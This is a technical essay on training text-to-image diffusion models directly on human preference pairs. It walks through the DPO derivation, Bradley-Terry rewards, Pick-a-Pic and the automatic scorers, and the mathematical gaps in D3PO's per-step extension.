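# Aligning image generators without a reward model: when a preference loss recovers the reward behind human comparisons

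## How image generators are trained on human comparisons

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into an image. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, and many then train it on human choices, in which a person picks the better of two images made for the same prompt. They usually do this in two stages, first fitting a reward model, a separate network that gives each image a score, and then adjusting the generator until its images score well. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) proposed dropping the reward model. Their method, D3PO, trains the generator directly on the choices. They say it "effectively functions as the optimal reward model" that could have been trained on the same feedback, which would mean that nothing is lost by doing without a separate reward model.

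D3PO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from language modelling that trains a model on pairs of outputs with a logistic loss and no reward model. Related methods are now common. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 aligned it with one of them, Diffusion-DPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO, reinforcement learning and learned reward models among the methods that current generators depend on.

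### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard construction, which begins by destroying images. Take a training image $x_0$ and, at each step $t$, shrink it slightly and add a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

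After $T$ steps, practically nothing of the image is left. Adding the noise involves no learning. Because the sum of Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, one can go from $x_0$ to any $x_t$ in a single draw, and training relies on this. The developer picks an image and a step at random, adds the noise, and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy image and the prompt $c$. The denoising error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, and training makes it small.

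Generation runs the other way. From the current noisy image the network computes where the slightly cleaner one should lie, and the sampler draws it from a Gaussian around that point:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ for the centre (in effect $x_t$ minus a share of the estimated noise, rescaled) and $\sigma_t$ for a fixed spread. The Gaussian shape is an approximation that works well when each step removes very little noise. Over a large step, the cleaner images compatible with $x_t$ may fall into several separate groups, which a single bell curve cannot describe. This is why the process uses many steps, typically 1,000 in the original design and usually 20 to 50 in the setting of Yang and colleagues.

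The probability of one step is therefore easy to compute: put the two noisy images into the Gaussian formula. The probability of a whole path from noise to picture is a product of such terms. The finished picture is harder, because countless paths can end in it and every one of them contributes:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

This is a sum over all denoising paths, written as an integral because noise varies continuously. The integral runs over all the intermediate images at once, each with as many dimensions as the final image (or as the compressed version that Stable Diffusion works with), and it has no closed form. A language model, by contrast, can compute the probability of its answer exactly by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word.

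Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *ImageReward* that latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images, offer no likelihood for what they generate. Lai and colleagues, however, say that a deterministic version of the sampler can calculate the likelihood, though with heavy computation, and that the denoising errors give a lower bound on its logarithm. Either way, DPO is difficult to apply to these models because its loss contains the probability of the complete output.

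### From choices to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $c$, the image that a person preferred (the winner, $x^w$) and the other one (the loser, $x^l$). To get from such pairs to a reward, meaning a number for how good an image is for its prompt, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each image has a reward $r(c,x)$ and that the chance of a choice depends on the difference alone:

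$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose image A has a reward one point above image B. Under the model, the chance that a person picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If B is one point above C, the gap between A and C is two points, and a person should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Real choices may not fit this pattern, and the formula doesn't account for ties or for differences in people's tastes.

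Predictions depend only on the difference in reward between images for the same prompt, so adding ten points to the reward of every image for that prompt changes no predictions. Comparisons can therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. "The reward behind the choices" always means the reward up to this constant.

The first stage of two-stage training fits a network $r_\phi$ to the pairs by minimising a logistic loss:

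$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x^w) - r_\phi(c,x^l)\big)\big].$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network already places the winner one point ahead and 1.31 if it places the winner one point behind. The correction in the second case is almost three times as strong. Over many judgments of the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, so 73 votes out of 100 for A pull the gap towards one point. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much raters disagree, and a unanimous vote would push it upward without limit.

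In the second stage the developer treats the generator as a policy, a probability distribution $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ over images for a prompt, and looks for the policy with the best value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r_\phi(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the generator as it was before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over images from the new policy, of the logarithm of its probability divided by the reference model's. With a small $\beta$ the generator chases the reward, and its images grow less varied. With a large $\beta$ it barely moves. The objective has a closed-form optimum, which is what DPO builds on.

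That optimum is hard to reach in practice. A reinforcement-learning algorithm has the generator produce new images, scores them, adjusts the weights and repeats. The score arrives only when the image is complete, so it is unclear how much each denoising step contributed to it. Xu and colleagues found that their reward model's scores did not separate good images from bad ones in the first 15 of 40 denoising steps but generally did after step 30, so they passed the reward's gradient directly back into a randomly chosen late step. To keep the generator close to its original behaviour, they added its original training loss rather than a KL penalty. Much real two-stage training departs from the objective above in similar ways. A proof that DPO is equivalent to two-stage training concerns an idealised version that uses exactly that objective and reaches its optimum.

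### Pick-a-Pic and the automatic scorers

Much of the public data on which generated images people prefer comes from a web application described in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Anyone with a Gmail or Discord account can type a prompt and receive two images. The user picks one or declares a tie, a new image replaces the rejected one, and the round repeats until the user changes the prompt. The chosen image stays on screen, so it can appear in several consecutive pairs. The version used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, and a later release has more than a million examples. The images come from a few generators of the time, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL.

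Unlike paid raters, these people wanted the pictures they asked for, but researchers have less control over what the sample contains. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the examples use prompts that recur more than 50 times, though these make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts. The data also mix the tastes of thousands of people, which a single Bradley-Terry reward averages over. User identifiers make it possible to separate these tastes, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes fitting personalised rewards to the recorded choices of the 631 most active users.

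Kirstain and colleagues used their data to train PickScore, one of several automatic scorers that take a prompt and an image and return a number. PickScore starts from CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into vectors so that matching ones lie close together. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, and the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a tie counted as half a win for each side. To keep popular prompts from dominating, the loss weights each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs. ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are similar scorers from other groups, trained on other raters' judgments. All of these scorers are reward models, even when researchers use them as neutral measures of other people's generators.

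| Scorer | Human choices | Who chose | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | trained annotators | BLIP |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | users of the web application | CLIP |
| HPS v2 (2023) | 798,000 | contractors | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | screened annotators and Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL |

PickScore predicted held-out Pick-a-Pic choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the first version of HPS and 61.1% for ImageReward. Random guessing gets 56.8%, since the measure gives half a point when only one of the label and the prediction is a tie. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because human experts scored 68.0%. That overstates the result, since the experts were friends and colleagues of the team who did not know what the user had in mind. The figures do show that these choices are hard for anyone to predict.

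Part of the reason is that many pairs are close. Wu and colleagues had ten people judge each group of images in their test set. Annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, two models of similar quality, and 93.1% of the time when they came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, because it treats choices as nearly random when the reward gap is small, but careless labelling of difficult pairs would also produce it. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to address both possibilities. They collected 9 to 19 judgments for each pair that their annotators labelled, kept only those with very high agreement for training, and had the scorer output a mean and a spread instead of a single number.

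### What one saves, and loses, by skipping the reward model

Yang and colleagues object to reward models because a good one requires a large dataset, a suitable architecture and much manual tuning. For example, image generators of the time often drew deformed bodies. Training a reward model to penalize these would first require a large set of deformed and well-formed figures generated from the same prompts. The development of ImageReward supports their objection. Annotation took two months, and the network then overfitted so quickly that Xu and colleagues had to freeze part of it and search over learning rates and batch sizes.

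But PickScore took less than an hour to train on eight GPUs, with no search over settings. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct methods do not save on labels either, because they rely on the same information about which output people prefer. The more dependable saving seems to come from skipping the second stage, which needs new images for every update and keeps several large networks in memory at once. *Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style training as relatively simple and stable compared with online reinforcement learning, but still uses reinforcement learning for its generator, with a reward built from explicit written criteria.

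A second objection is that the generator can exploit the reward model's errors. Because a reward model only approximates human judgment, a generator trained to maximise its score may produce images that score high but look bad, a failure known as reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) induced this failure by training a generator called Janus-Pro to maximise HPS. As the score rose, the images became garish and over-saturated, with distorted objects and duplicated limbs, and after about 1,200 steps the metrics began to collapse. The team then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of the pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward reached 68% with ties counted as half. Janus-Pro builds its images token by token and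 is not a diffusion model, so the training run is only indirect evidence about diffusion models, but the test of the scorers does not depend on the generator.

Training without a scorer does not necessarily avoid the problem, because if DPO contains the reward that the comparisons imply, it may also contain that reward's mistakes.

Training a generator directly on human comparisons means giving up a separate scorer, which can judge images for new prompts without further human labour. A scorer can rank the output of any generator, compare whole models, or label new pairs for the next round of training. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select the best of many candidate images for a prompt, people preferred the selected image to the plain model's output 71.4% of the time. A directly trained generator does have an implicit reward, but it is a ratio of image probabilities, which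 is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

Whether the trade is as good as Yang and colleagues say depends on three questions. Is the proof behind DPO valid given its assumptions? Do those assumptions hold for a diffusion model, where the probability of a finished image is impractical to compute? Does the result still hold for real data, in which people disagree and most of the prompts a generator will receive never appear?

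## The proof that a preference loss contains a reward

The case for dropping the reward model rests on a derivation for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). In the second stage of two-stage training, the best policy for a given reward has an exact formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* solves this formula for the reward, so that every policy yields a reward, and then trains the policy by fitting that reward to human choices. The derivation also applies when the output $x$ is an image, as long as the generator can compute $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ for any image it might produce.

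### The best policy for a known reward

Fix a prompt $c$ and a reward $r$. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies each image's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's reward, then divides by the partition function $Z(c)$ so that the resulting probabilities sum to one.

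To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

Now substitute this expression for $r$ in the objective. The reference model drops out, and for any policy $p$ at all

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(c) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

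Only the last term depends on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $p^*$ alone reaches the maximum, which is $\beta\log Z(c)$.

Suppose a generator can draw only three images for a prompt, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and let $\beta = 1$. The weights in the fourth column sum to $Z = 2.79$.

| Image | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal ÷ reference |
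|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The optimal policy draws C, the best image, about half the time. Its expected reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence is 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the objective. The untrained generator scores 0.70. A generator that always drew C would score 0.39, because moving all the probability onto an image that the reference model seldom draws adds more to the KL penalty than to the reward. The optimal share of C depends on $\beta$, rising to 0.80 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and falling to 0.35 when $\beta$ is 2.

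Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward functions can therefore lead to different policies even if they rank every pair of outputs alike. A method that replaces the reward model has to get the sizes of the gaps between rewards right as well as their order.

### Running the formula backwards

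We can work out $Z$ by hand for three images, but for a real model it is a sum over everything the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating it takes a lot of computation even when the reward is known, so the closed form is hard to use directly.

The Bradley-Terry model offers a way around this, because it uses only the difference between two rewards. Take the expression for $r$ above and subtract its value for the loser from its value for the winner:

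$$r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z(c)$ is the same for both images, so it cancels. In the last column of the table, every entry is lower than the reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.03, so the gaps between entries are still exactly 1 and 1. The cancellation requires both images to have the same prompt, because two different prompts would have different partition functions.

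The last step is to put the model in training where $p^*$ stood. Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)},$$

and the DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with this quantity in place of the reward network's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c,x^w) - \hat r_\theta(c,x^l)\big)\Big].$$

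Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, for two images under two models, and training generates no new images. The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, which enters through $\beta$ and the reference model.

At the start of training the two models are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives the wrong choice. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important. When they trained without it, their language model degenerated into repeating a single word.

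$Z(c)$ also cancels when people rank several outputs at once. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining output, and $Z(c)$ cancels in the probability of each choice.

### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

A reward can be any set of numbers, but implicit rewards are restricted. For example, they cannot all be positive, because a policy cannot make every image more likely than before. No policy in the three-image example has implicit rewards of exactly 0, 1 and 2. This restriction might seem to mean that DPO can learn only some of the rewards that a separate network could.

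Rafailov and colleagues show that the restriction loses no generality. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone, so that $r'(c,x) = r(c,x) + f(c)$ for some function $f$. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Adding ten points to each reward in the example multiplies all three weights and $Z$ by $e^{10}$, so the probabilities stay at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The predicted choices and the optimal policy therefore depend only on the reward's equivalence class.

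Every class contains an implicit reward. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(c)$ from any member $r$ gives another member of the class, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the formula for $r$, this new member equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model, so it is the implicit reward. In the example, the subtraction turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

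Each class also contains at most one implicit reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(c)$. Then one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(c)/\beta)$ for every image. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be 1 and the policies are the same.

Classes of rewards and policies therefore match one to one, so a search over all policies with the DPO loss covers the same reward gaps as a search over all reward functions with the reward-model loss. An implicit reward can rank images for a given prompt, but it cannot be used to compare the quality of images for different prompts, because the missing constant may differ between the prompts.

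### Two senses of "optimal reward"

The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model", and the D3PO paper says that its method functions as the optimal reward model. Such claims can mean two things, only one of which is about people's preferences.

The weaker sense is that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Lai and colleagues state this for any policy that produces only images the reference model can also produce. Substituting $\hat r_\theta$ into the closed form gives $p_\theta$. This also holds for a generator not trained on preferences, because its implicit reward is zero for every image, and the best policy for a reward that is the same for every image is the reference model. It holds too for a generator trained on accidentally reversed labels. With rewards of 0, −1 and −2 in the example, the policy would still be exactly optimal for its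 implicit reward, even though it would draw A, the image people like least, 78% of the time and C only 4% of the time.

The stronger claim is that minimising the DPO loss makes the implicit reward equal to the one behind people's choices, up to a constant for each prompt. To prove it, consider one pair of images, $x$ and $x'$, and let $P$ be the chance that a person prefers $x$. Let $\Delta$ be the implicit reward of $x$ minus that of $x'$. Over many judgments, the average loss on this pair is

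$$-P\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

which is how *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the expected DPO loss. Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - P$. The slope rises steadily as $\Delta$ grows, so the loss has a single minimum, at the point where the predicted win rate equals the real one. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model says, then $P = \sigma(r - r')$, and the minimum lies exactly where the implicit gap equals the true gap. When this holds across all the images for a prompt, the implicit reward is the true reward plus a constant, and the closed form turns it into $p^*$.

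In the three-image example, the one-point gaps again give choice rates of 73%, and the two-point gap gives 88%. If all three pairs occur equally often, the lowest possible loss is 0.51. It cannot reach zero because people sometimes pick the image with the lower reward. If the model puts C three points ahead of A instead of two, the loss on that pair rises from 0.37 to 0.41, because the model is more confident but people still choose A in 12% of judgments.

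Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result for language models that solve mathematical problems, with an AI judge's score as the reward. The proof requires the lower-scoring answer to win at the Bradley-Terry rate, but their training pairs always mark the higher-scoring answer as the winner. This removes the information about the size of the gap between two scores, which is carried only by how often the lower-scoring answer wins.

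### What the stronger claim requires

The first requirement is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one reward that they all share. Matching a win rate then also matches the reward gap, and a single set of rewards can match all the win rates at once. A mixture of tastes can violate this requirement. Suppose half the raters have rewards of 0, 3 and 6 for images A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. Together they pick B over A in 73% of judgments and C over B in 73%. A single Bradley-Terry reward would then imply that they pick C over A in 88%, but they do so in only 75%.

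In such a case the loss still has a minimum, but the reward found there doesn't match any rater's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the fit to pooled, anonymous labels as a projection: training finds the logistic model closest to the observed choice rates. For the two groups of raters, with each pair equally common, that model spaces the three images 0.71 points apart and predicts choice rates of 67%, 67% and 80%. The spacing also depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset, which would make no difference under a true Bradley-Terry reward. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and C, the spacing would shrink to about 0.55, and if hardly any were, it would grow to about 0.98.

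*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming Bradley-Terry. It finds that, at the minimum of the loss, DPO adds probability to outputs that are more common among winners than among losers. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO treats annotators as uniform and so favours the majority's preferences. A separate reward model would not fix this, because it minimises the same loss over the same reward gaps. If both methods can fit any gaps, they reach the same compromise and the same policy. DPO can therefore match two-stage training without the Bradley-Terry assumption, although the assumption still matters for recovering what people want.

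The reference model must also give every relevant image a nonzero probability. The implicit reward divides by that probability, so it is undefined where the probability is zero. In the closed form, the probability is a factor, so an image that the reference model can never generate keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Because images vary continuously, the probabilities become densities and $Z$ becomes an integral, which must be finite. It is finite if the reward has an upper limit. A diffusion model that adds Gaussian noise at every step meets the nonzero requirement in theory, since a Gaussian density is never zero, but the density can be so small that the image would never turn up in training.

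Matching win rates determines reward gaps only between images that the comparisons connect. Suppose people had compared A with B but never C with either. The loss would fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.63, but C could have a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 without changing the loss. People don't need to compare every pair directly, because judgments of A against B and of B against C also determine the gap between A and C. Rafailov and colleagues leave the exact conditions on the data to earlier statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model.

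Theorists often assume this connection. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, draw both members of each pair independently from the reference model, so with unlimited data every possible pair eventually appears. In a real dataset, a prompt with only two images connects only those two. How the trained generator treats every other picture for that prompt then depends on how the network generalises, which the proof does not cover. The same is true of a reward model's scores for pictures nobody has compared.

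The proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimum. It lets $p$ be any distribution, and Shi and colleagues describe the models in the original theory as tabular, meaning that each output has its own adjustable probability. A neural network shares its weights across all images and prompts, so making one image more likely changes the probabilities of others, and the network may be unable to represent $p^*$. Two-stage training has a corresponding requirement for its reward network. If only one of the two networks fails to meet its requirement, the methods can produce different policies even with unlimited data.

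The proof assumes unlimited data because $P$ is the true win rate, and a finite dataset supplies only the observed rate. If each pair is judged only once, the chosen image has an observed win rate of 100%, and the loss on that pair alone pushes the reward gap up without limit. As with a mixture of tastes, the loss then fails to recover people's reward, but the two methods may still agree, since a fully flexible reward model would fit the same observed rates.

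Finally, training has to reach the global minimum. This condition is fairly easy to meet for a tabular model. The loss is convex in the gaps between log-probabilities, and these gaps are differences between the model's parameters, so every local minimum is a global one. With a neural network, the loss is not convex in the weights. In practice, developers also stop after a set number of updates, often well before the loss has settled.

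### A disputed extra condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of D3PO, argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the proof also relies on an unstated assumption. They say DPO and two-stage training pursue the same objective only if the optimal policy gives the higher probability to the preferred output in every pair.

That can fail. If the reference probabilities in the example change to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the optimal ones become 0.71, 0.17 and 0.12. The log-ratios are now −0.24, 0.76 and 1.76, and the gaps between them are still exactly 1. People prefer C to A in 88% of judgments, yet the optimal policy draws A six times as often. Recovering the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the best image becomes the most likely one, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a poor reference model. Two-stage training ends at the same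 policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept that two-stage training can favour the worse output, and concede in an appendix that the algebra behind the loss holds whether or not it does.

They argue for a difference on the grounds that the loss on a pair always falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, so DPO would continue past the optimum. To prove this, they move a little probability from the loser to the winner in the optimal policy and show that the loss drops. But their calculation counts each pair only with the preferred output as the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the less preferred output sometimes wins too, as A does against C in 12% of judgments. When those judgments are included, the same shift raises the loss.

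The second problem with the proof is that this step never uses the assumption that the condition fails. The step would work equally well where the condition holds, which would contradict the other half of the theorem, where the optimal policy does minimise the loss. The condition doesn't belong among the requirements. The argument does describe training on a single verdict per pair, where the loss has no finite minimum for any reference model.

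### How far the derivation reaches

Shi and colleagues state a proposition that assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation, and model classes that contain the true reward and the optimal policy. Under these assumptions, DPO and two-stage training both achieve the best possible value of the objective, so skipping the reward model does not reduce the value achieved.

This result concerns where the two methods end. Shi and colleagues add that their paths and speeds differ, and an early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that the difference can be large. They trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so they could measure success exactly. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the classifier. If both methods had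 reached their shared optimum, their rewards would have matched, so PPO, at least, had stopped short.

The algebra also cannot establish whether people choose in the Bradley-Terry way or how close a trained network comes to the minimum. The closed form does show how accurate the method must be. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At that setting, a reward gap of one point, or a 73% preference, multiplies the odds of the better output over the worse by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A model that put the preference at 75% would get those odds wrong by a factor of 2.7.

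## Extending the proof to every denoising step

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the DPO proof around single denoising steps because a step's probability is easy to compute, unlike that of a finished image. Their argument for D3PO combines a formula for the best policy at each step, a bound on the error of an approximation, and an assumption about which steps deserve credit for a good image. The formula and the bound contain mistakes, and the assumption is false if taken literally. A later result for language models repairs most of the argument, but it supports a different loss from D3PO's.

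Memory was another reason to work step by step. Yang and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 gigabytes for each noisy image on the path, even when it adjusts only a small set of added weights, and that a loss on the whole path would need more than 100 gigabytes.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task through states, actions and rewards. In D3PO, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy is the step probability $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The chosen image becomes part of the next state, so nothing outside the generator affects the path. The return is the sum of the rewards along the path. Since people judge only the finished picture, the whole reward can come at the last step.

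People cannot judge noisy images, so the proof values them by where they lead. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Yang and colleagues put this quantity where the original proof had the reward of an image. At each state, the policy should maximise the expected $Q^*$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model's distribution over next steps. Their Proposition 1 gives the solution as

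$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

They then assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with $Q^*$ as the reward, an approximation that Proposition 2 is meant to justify. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for step $t$ is

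$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with one denoising step in place of a complete image.

### A partition function that does not cancel

Proposition 1 leaves out the partition function $Z(s)$, which here is the sum of the weights $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(Q^*/\beta)$ over all possible next images. With it restored, the log-ratio becomes

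$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s).$$

The proof in the appendix rewrites the objective as a KL divergence between the policy and the unnormalized weights, and sets that divergence to zero. No policy can make it zero unless the weights sum to one.

Omitting $Z$ would have been harmless for whole images, where it depends only on the prompt, but in the per-step proof it depends on the state, which includes the current noisy image. D3PO starts both images from the same noise, so $Z$ cancels at the first step. The sampler then adds fresh noise to each path separately, so from the second step on, the two paths are in different states with different partition functions.

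Suppose $\beta = 1$ and noisy image 1 has two equally likely endings, picture 1a with reward 2 and picture 1b with reward 0. At the last step, $Q^*$ is simply the reward. For noisy image 1, $\log Z$ is 1.43, so the log-ratio is 0.57 for 1a and −1.43 for 1b. Noisy image 2 also has two equally likely endings, 2a and 2b, but both have reward 2. Its $\log Z$ is therefore 2, and both log-ratios are zero. A $Q^*$ of 2 thus corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.57 in one state and 0 in the other.

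People would choose 1a and 2a equally often, yet the optimal policy's log-ratios predict that 1a wins 64% of the time. Training on comparisons of these two pictures therefore pushes the model away from the optimal policy. The log-ratios can also get the order wrong. If 2a and 2b each had a reward of 3, people would prefer 2a to 1a in 73% of judgments, while the log-ratios would still predict 36%.

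The log-ratio measures how much better a step is than the alternatives from the same noisy image, a quantity called the advantage in reinforcement learning. A good step can have a large advantage even if it starts from a noisy image that is unlikely to become a good picture, so comparing advantages from different noisy images does not show which path leads to the better picture.

Others have noticed the same problem outside image generation. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, point out that the partition function depends on the current state and so cannot cancel when a task takes several turns. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises methods that train a model on contrasting input images and cancel two partition functions even though they belong to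 different images. By contrast, *RoDiF* (2026), a method for robots controlled by diffusion models, compares two actions in the same state, so the state's value cancels.

Even after $Z$ is restored, the proof has a problem because it optimises each state separately. The best score available at a state, $\beta\log Z(s)$, varies between noisy images, so a policy can gain by steering towards states where it is high. Suppose the shared starting noise leads to noisy image 1 or noisy image 2 with equal probability. Both can end in a picture with reward 2, so under optimal continuation both first steps have a $Q^*$ of 2, and Proposition 1 leaves their probabilities at 50% even with $Z$ restored. The generator would then draw 1a 44% of the time and 2a 25%, although the two have equal rewards. The closed form for whole images gives each of them 32%.

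### Replacing returns with expected returns

The Bradley-Terry model in D3PO's derivation compares the returns of two actual paths, whereas $Q^*$ is an average over the ways a path could continue. Proposition 2 bounds the difference this makes to the predicted chance of a choice. It assumes that each return follows a normal distribution with mean $Q^*$ and variance $v$, and that $Q^*$ stays between two limits. With $\xi = \exp(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min})$, it states that the error is below

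$$\frac{(\xi^2+1)(e^{v}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a $Q^*$ range of 1, a variance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.20. For a range of 2 and a variance of 0.5 it is 3.05. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so in that case the bound is empty.

The printed proof does not establish even this much, because it computes the average chance of a choice by dividing the mean of the numerator by the mean of the denominator. The mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means. If two independent returns have means 2 points apart and a variance of 0.5 each, the average chance of choosing the better path is 84%, but the proof's calculation gives 88%.

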